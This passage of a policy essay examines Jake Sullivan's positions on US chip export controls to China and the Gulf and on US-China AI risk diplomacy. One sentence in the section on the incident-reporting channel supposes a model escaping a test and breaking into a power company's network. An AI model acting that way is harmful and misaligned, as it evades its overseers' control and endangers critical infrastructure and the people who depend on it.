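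The H200 was a larger concession because it is much more powerful. After meeting Xi Jinping in 2025, Trump said he would allow the sales, and Huang spent months lobbying for them, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). On January 15, 2026, BIS replaced its presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Exporters had to certify that there was enough supply for American customers and send the chips for testing in the United States, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Buyers had to vet their own customers and keep blacklisted users from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis (2026), another law firm. The government also collected a 25% tariff as the chips passed through the United States.

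In March 2026, Sullivan rejected the argument that the sales would let the United States earn money and keep some influence in the Chinese market while managing the security risks. He told The Wire China that lack of compute was China's biggest problem at the frontier, and that "we're essentially solving China's problem for it." The customer checks also depend on separating civilian users from military ones, which he thinks is impossible in China.

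In November 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) revealed that companies had asked to send China 3.4 million AI chips and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. Of these, 150,000 were for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026). Both companies are on the Pentagon's 2026 list of alleged Chinese military companies, although the Pentagon added some approved buyers only after they got their licenses. The listings support Sullivan's point about civil-military fusion, but they do not prove that the companies would use these chips for the military.

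Far fewer chips arrived. Reuters reported in November that around 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval, and that several large internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. Beijing seems to have preferred its companies to use Nvidia chips outside the mainland. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that most of each company's allowance had to stay there. The sales therefore did less to solve China's problem than Sullivan feared, but mainly because Beijing chose to limit imports.

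As of December 4, 2026, the rules were these:

- **The H200 and similar chips.** BIS can still license sales to China case by case. Nvidia, which sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips in the quarter ending in October, has stopped shipping them and has not explained why.
- **Blackwell chips, one generation newer.** These remain off limits. Congressional leaders have agreed to put a ban of at least 18 months into the annual defense bill, along with a 30-day window for Congress to block licenses for other advanced chips, according to Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. The bill is not yet law.
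- **Chips in other countries that Chinese companies use remotely.** Since November 19, exporters have needed a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that provides Chinese companies with significant compute, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance." An H200 rates about 15,800, so the limit is equivalent to roughly 760 of them, far fewer than a frontier training run uses.

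### Chips for the Gulf

In August 2025, Sullivan supported selling American chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. When Labenz asked him about Trump's deals with the two countries, he said he wanted the world to run on American AI and American chips. He wouldn't blacklist them over democracy and human rights, though he thought those issues should be part of the discussion.

His first condition was that the buyers prevent the diversion of chips to China and guard against insiders, cyberattacks and physical intrusion. He also wanted to limit the number of chips. He said the United States had long depended on the Middle East for oil and should not come to depend on it for compute, so American companies should do the "lion's share" of their construction at home. He wanted the leading training runs to be in the United States too, which would mean fixing the shortage of electric power.

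He did not say what the limit should be, and the announcements were too vague at the time for him to judge whether they met his conditions. The November 2026 rule at least gives Washington a way to impose such conditions, because it restores license requirements for groups of countries that include both Gulf states. Electricity may be the harder problem, because if American data centers cannot get enough of it, a strict cap on the Gulf would reduce the total compute available to American companies and work against the lead he wants to protect.

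### How large is the lead, and how leaky are the controls?

At the Harvard forum in October 2026, Sullivan credited the six-month American lead largely to chips. China makes only about 4% as many chips as Nvidia, he said, but smuggling and remote access bring its effective share closer to 40%, according to The Harvard Crimson.

Ylli Bajraktari, who runs a think tank on technological competition and spoke at the same forum, agreed that the United States was ahead but called the race increasingly "neck and neck." These views, like David Sacks's similar estimate, are informed judgments, not measurements, and the answer could depend on whether you compare released models or unreleased ones.

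The chip figures are harder to corroborate, and the Crimson reported no source for them. Technopolis News mentions critics who trace as much as 20% of Nvidia's revenue to demand linked to China. Adding China's own 4% would give about 24%, well below 40%. The comparison is rough because revenue share can differ from chip share, and a Chinese company that rents from a foreign data center may not be counted as Chinese demand. Even so, 40% is best treated as a rough and possibly high estimate.

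By Sullivan's figures, China produces the equivalent of 4% of Nvidia's output but has the use of 40%, so 90% of its supply comes through smuggling and remote access. If he is right, enforcement that stopped half of this would cut China's total from 40% to 22%, and stopping all of it would leave 4%. His figures also suggest that the limits on chipmaking equipment have worked fairly well, despite his doubts about them, but that China has gotten around the limits on the chips themselves on a large scale. In March he had described the gap in compute between China and the West as "night and day," which is hard to reconcile with the 40% figure.

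Some of the leakage came from confusion over the rules. After the Trump administration stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, Chinese companies may have bought Blackwell chips without the required licenses through subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, according to Quartz (2026). investingLive (2026) reported that Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, thought such purchases had very likely happened at scale. BIS clarified on May 31, 2026 that the license requirement still applied, but let data centers keep running the chips they already had. Under the tougher November rule, data centers already serving Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days to get a license or face future export restrictions.

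Remote access is probably easier to police than smuggling, because a data center has a known owner who will want to buy more chips. But enforcement also works against Sullivan's aim of spreading American technology, because the November rule adds license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, the kind of markets he wants it to reach. The rule exempts qualifying American-headquartered companies there, so the burden falls mostly on local and other foreign operators.

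Even perfectly enforced chip controls would not stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one and avoids much of the expense of reaching the frontier by itself. But the controls do limit how many experiments the developer can run and how many users it can serve. People often cite DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose models impressed the industry in early 2025, as proof that the controls failed. Sullivan replied in The Wire China that DeepSeek's own chief executive would name lack of compute as its main constraint.

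This is a better argument than his other one in the same interview, that China wants the controls removed because they are effective. A government can also want a restriction removed because it is expensive or insulting. Evidence from DeepSeek suggests that the controls make Chinese progress harder, but that distillation and efficient training keep the gap in capability much smaller than the gap in chips.

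### Invention is not enough

In *The Tech High Ground*, Sullivan argues that a lead in invention will not be enough. Americans tend to see the competition as a race to the next breakthrough, and assume that economic and military power will follow. China has concentrated instead on producing at scale, putting technology to use quickly and controlling inputs that other countries cannot do without. It makes more than 70% of the world's lithium-ion batteries, for example, and used its hold on the supply chain to move ahead in battery innovation.

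Sullivan's emphasis has changed. In August 2025 he talked about winning the race to powerful AI, but by the spring of 2026 he was calling the image of a race to a finish line "misleading and counterproductive."

Sullivan argues that production matters because manufacturing and invention strengthen each other. When factories leave, the engineers' practical knowledge goes with them, and the country gradually loses its ability to improve the product. He wants the government to support strategic industries with public investment, price floors, purchasing and faster permits, and to coordinate with allies so that no country has to make everything itself. He cites Operation Warp Speed, the program that developed and deployed COVID-19 vaccines, as evidence that the government can do this quickly. The precedent is encouraging but limited, because an industrial strategy covering computing, biotechnology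 and clean energy lacks a vaccine program's clear end point.

On diffusion, Sullivan draws on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, who has shown that countries gain productivity by adopting inventions widely as well as by making them. Sullivan thinks the Soviet Union lost the Cold War technology competition at the adoption stage. He wants Washington to offer other countries financing and technical help so that they can choose American systems over China's cheap, ready-made packages.

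Production also affects the chip controls. China dominates the processing of rare earths, which go into magnets and many other products, and its threat to withhold them in 2025 made Washington much more cautious about new measures. Sullivan warns in the essay that fear of retaliation will make protective measures harder to impose. He told The Wire China that his own administration had seen the problem but had not moved "fast enough or ambitiously enough." Until the United States and its allies can process enough rare earths themselves, Beijing will be able to use its supply to retaliate against any controls Washington imposes.

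## What does he think the US and China can agree on?

Sullivan thinks the United States and China can agree on ways to reduce dangers that threaten them both, while each keeps trying to lead in AI. He does not expect any agreement to end the rivalry.

### Competition without a winner

In August 2025, Labenz asked Sullivan on The Cognitive Revolution what a stable relationship between two great powers with powerful AI might look like. Sullivan said there would be no end state in which one side simply won, so the two countries would have to live alongside each other. This was the managed competition of the later Biden years. He summed up the competition as "compete like hell." The other half was diplomacy, much of which he conducted himself in talks with his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi.

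Sullivan is skeptical of a grand bargain because he sees competition as a "chronic condition" that no single deal can cure. He also rejects regime change as a goal. He expects Xi to stay firmly in power, and thinks American policy should protect American interests whatever kind of government China has.

Labenz contrasted this with *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei wanted democracies to use export controls to keep their lead, build an alliance, and eventually persuade China to "give up competing with democracies" in return for the benefits of AI. Labenz said this basically amounted to regime change. Sullivan praised Amodei's ethics but said he had a different view of regime change.

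His answer addressed Labenz's interpretation more than Amodei's proposal, since China's present government could in principle decide to stop competing. But Amodei's plan still conflicts with Sullivan's wider view, because Sullivan expects both countries to keep competing. Both men want the United States to keep its lead and deny China the best chips, but Sullivan would use that lead to stay safe during the competition rather than to end it, as Amodei would.

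Labenz then asked whether both countries would have to stop pursuing strategic dominance, since each would otherwise fear that the other was about to achieve it. Sullivan admitted that his answer would sound "a little evasive." He thought it was too soon for declarations about dominance and preferred some ambiguity. For now, he wanted the United States to stay ahead at the frontier, to make sure no other country got so far ahead that Americans had no defense, and to keep talking to Beijing so that neither side miscalculated.

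China could share two of these aims, since it also wants to avoid miscalculation and being left defenseless. But the two countries cannot both be ahead, and a large enough American lead would put China in the position Sullivan wants the United States to avoid. Ambiguity postpones this problem, but any serious agreement to limit AI would bring it back.

### What he negotiated in office

Sullivan and Wang prepared a proposal for Biden and Xi to order talks on AI risk. Diplomats and experts from the two countries then met in Geneva in 2024, the first meeting of its kind. Sullivan concedes in his January 2026 essay that the meeting produced no significant results, although the two sides identified areas of risk that needed more work.

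In November 2024, Biden and Xi jointly affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons." Sullivan says this simple statement took about a year to negotiate. Chinese officials are wary of American proposals to reduce risk, and Russia had opposed similar language in multilateral bodies, so Beijing had to be willing to differ visibly from Moscow.

On PBS, Sullivan described the statement as an agreement that neither country would ever let an AI decide to use nuclear weapons, but the text only affirms the need for human control over that decision. It has no provisions for verification, and it covers only the decision. AI could still supply the warnings and analysis that leaders rely on in a crisis, when they may have only minutes to question them. The statement shows that Beijing will negotiate about AI and nuclear weapons while competing hard. It is weaker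 evidence that Beijing will accept limits on things it wants to do, since neither government had much reason to want an AI launching its missiles.

Sullivan wants further talks to cover more than terrorism and misalignment. He also worries that military AI could leave less time for decisions and start or escalate a war by accident, and that AI-powered trading could crash financial markets. He values the unofficial talks among academics and business leaders but thinks only governments can do this job.

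### Why AI is harder than nuclear arms control

Sullivan calls these talks a modern version of arms control, and told PBS that they must be as serious, technical and sustained as the Cold War negotiations. In the January essay he gives five reasons why they will be harder.

The first is verification. Inspectors can detect missiles and warheads by their signatures, but nobody can count algorithms that way or discover everything a model can do. A government that accepted a limit would worry that the other was secretly training something stronger, and that worry would give it a reason to cheat too. An agreement on compute might be easier to check, because data centers are large and inspectors could count the chips inside. They would still need to know what the chips were doing, and better training methods would let a developer do more with the permitted number.

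AI also blurs the line between civilian and military uses. The line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has long experience of policing it. But the same AI model can advance medical research and help someone build a weapon. A country that held back a dangerous capability might therefore also be giving up cures and economic growth, which makes any agreement a greater sacrifice.

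Cold War arms control dealt mainly with states that threatened each other, whereas AI talks must also address terrorists and misaligned systems. This complicates a deal because the two governments would have to control what other people can obtain. For example, Chinese companies are spreading open-weight models worldwide, and Beijing might have to restrict these models to keep dangerous capabilities away from terrorists. But these threats are also the best reason to expect an agreement, since neither country gains from an engineered epidemic. The Cold War offers a partial precedent, because Washington and Moscow also cooperated to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, as Sullivan told Labenz.

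A fourth difficulty is that several competing private companies develop American AI. If a president promised Beijing that they would stop at a certain point, he would need their cooperation or a law to compel them. Chinese negotiators could reasonably question whether he could keep that promise.

Finally, nuclear negotiators largely knew what a warhead did, whereas AI experts still disagree about how far and how fast AI will advance. Negotiators with different expectations will struggle to agree on how much a limit matters, and any threshold they choose could be out of date before they sign.

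Sullivan doubts that a copy of the IAEA would work for AI, because AI has so many uses. But he told PBS that there should "ultimately" be a new international institution for AI safety and alignment. It would help countries manage the risks together, possibly including economic and financial disruption. Its members would include companies and civil society as well as governments.

Including companies makes sense, since they know the most about the models and would have to carry out many of the rules. But Sullivan has not said whether the institution could inspect anyone or enforce anything, or how it would stop companies from weakening the rules that bind them. In July 2026, China founded its own body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which focuses on open-source models and developing countries. A global institution would now have to compete with or absorb it.

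### When would mutual restraint work?

In the eight-worlds essay, Sullivan and Feldman consider a more ambitious agreement, in which both countries limit AI development while building safety systems that can keep pace. Its prospects depend heavily on how easy it is to catch up.

In World One, where superintelligence is possible, catching up is hard and China is racing, both countries have a strong interest in keeping control of the technology. But Sullivan and Feldman think a restraint agreement would be fragile, because the two countries distrust each other, compliance is hard to verify and either side could gain by breaking it. World Three is the same except that catching up is easy. An agreement would still be hard to enforce there, but they think it could be more viable, because both governments would know that superintelligence might spread to terrorists and rogue states.

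Another reason, which the essay leaves implicit, is that a country gains less from cheating if the other side can soon copy the result. As a made-up example, suppose that a country gains 10 points for every month its lead lasts, but loses 100 points from the added risk of disaster if it breaks the agreement. Cheating then benefits the country only if its lead lasts more than ten months. A two-year lead would bring a net gain of 140 points, while a three-month lead would bring a net loss of 70.

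In World Two, where China is not racing, the United States could slow down without a treaty. If AI stays bounded, loss of control is a smaller concern, and talks would deal more with biological, cyber and military misuse.

### What Trump and Xi agreed in 2026

In February 2026 Sullivan told PBS that Trump and Xi should put AI risk near the top of their agenda and set their teams to work on it. They met three times by the end of November:

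- **Beijing, May.** They agreed to launch a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*.
- **Washington, September.** They established an AI dialogue, with another exchange due in November, and agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from the two governments, except that the White House wrote "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI in general.
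- **Shenzhen, November.** Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

Sullivan got the talks he had asked for. China's commerce ministry announced that they began within the trade negotiations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Senior officials on both sides therefore pay attention to them, but either government can also suspend them more easily over a tariff dispute. The meetings look more like managed competition than a grand bargain. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that they produced a framework for reducing tariffs and extended a trade truce, but only until January 10, 2027.

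The incident channel could be more useful than the 2024 statement, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the governments had not said who would staff it, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article that EconoTimes cites, Christopher LaRoche warned that without shared criteria one country could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

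If a Chinese model escaped a test and broke into an American power company's network, Beijing might hesitate to report it. Washington might not believe it was an accident, especially since China has planted malware in American infrastructure before. A channel would help only if the two sides had already agreed on what to report and what evidence to share. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive, which seems a sensible first step toward such an agreement.

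Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also expected the November exchange to cover checks on advanced systems before release and human authority over consequential decisions. China's public summary listed neither topic. The checks resemble the testing Sullivan has proposed at home. As of November 17, the governments had not announced a date for the exchange, and it is unclear whether it took place.

### Pacing the frontier

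In September 2026, Amodei called on AI developers to "pace the frontier," or slow development of the most advanced models. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind quickly endorsed the idea, as did Elon Musk. Amodei combined it with tighter export controls and a crackdown on distillation, to keep the democracies' lead as large as possible. *The seemingly irrelevant Xi-Trump summit points to an increasingly relevant N-2 problem* (García Herrero, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry dismissed the proposal as fearmongering. García Herrero argues that China has good reasons to refuse, because it is closing the gap in models and adding electricity much faster than the United States.

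At the Harvard forum on October 5, Sullivan said he did not think China was ready for an agreement on pacing, but he did not believe "we will get through this period" without some diplomacy between the two countries, according to The Harvard Crimson. He said perhaps the most important race was to avoid a race to the bottom, in which each country is so intent on beating the other that neither takes the necessary safety steps. His reply to Ted Cruz, that American killer robots are no different from Chinese ones, follows the same reasoning, since building a dangerous technology first does not remove the danger.

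Sullivan is probably right about China, but Washington was not ready either. García Herrero notes that Trump had posted that he wanted AI "exactly where it is." Weeks after the forum, Trump rejected global regulation while in Shenzhen. In ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University said that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe but also prize AI as a means of competing, which makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

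If both countries slowed AI development by the same amount, the United States would keep its lead, so China would be agreeing to stay behind. A shared limit on capabilities would appeal more to China, which could keep catching up until it reached the limit. Sullivan has not said which he would support. His wish to stay ahead suggests he would prefer an equal slowdown, which China has less reason to accept.

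### Do the chip controls undermine the talks?

Sullivan wants Beijing to cooperate on AI safety while Washington denies it the chips it needs to compete. In *The Tech High Ground*, he argues that greater technological strength will give the United States "more leverage to secure agreements on risk management." An obvious objection is that the chip controls destroy the trust that cooperation requires. Sullivan admits that there is no formula for the right balance and that finding it will take trial and error.

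The record so far tends to support him. The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement both came after the Biden administration had imposed its controls. In 2026, the new American rule on remote access to chips took effect on November 19, the same day that Xi called in Shenzhen for cooperation on safety. The controls have not stopped the two governments from talking, though they do cause friction, and analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) named the new restrictions among the threats to the détente.

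Talks can also be worthwhile without much trust. Former American officials told Chow that the AI dialogue gives Washington valuable insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. A channel for reporting accidents is most useful between countries that distrust each other, if each has some reason to believe the other's reports.

A restraint agreement would be much harder to reconcile with the controls, because each country would have to give up an advantage and rely on the other to do the same. Amodei's proposal linked pacing to tighter controls, which made it easy for Beijing to see pacing as a way to hold China back. The eight-worlds framework also suggests that chip controls, by making it harder to catch up, move the world away from World Three and toward World One, where a restraint agreement is more fragile. The controls would make it harder for China to cheat, which might reassure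 Washington, but Beijing would get no similar reassurance about the United States.

The claim about leverage is also incomplete. An advantage helps in a negotiation if the other side wants relief and can get it by making concessions. Sullivan has not said what China could do on AI safety that would lead him to relax the controls. Beijing's reluctance to import H200s suggests that it values access to at least some American chips less than he assumes. Controls that are not negotiable may still keep the United States ahead, but they give China little reason to sign an agreement.
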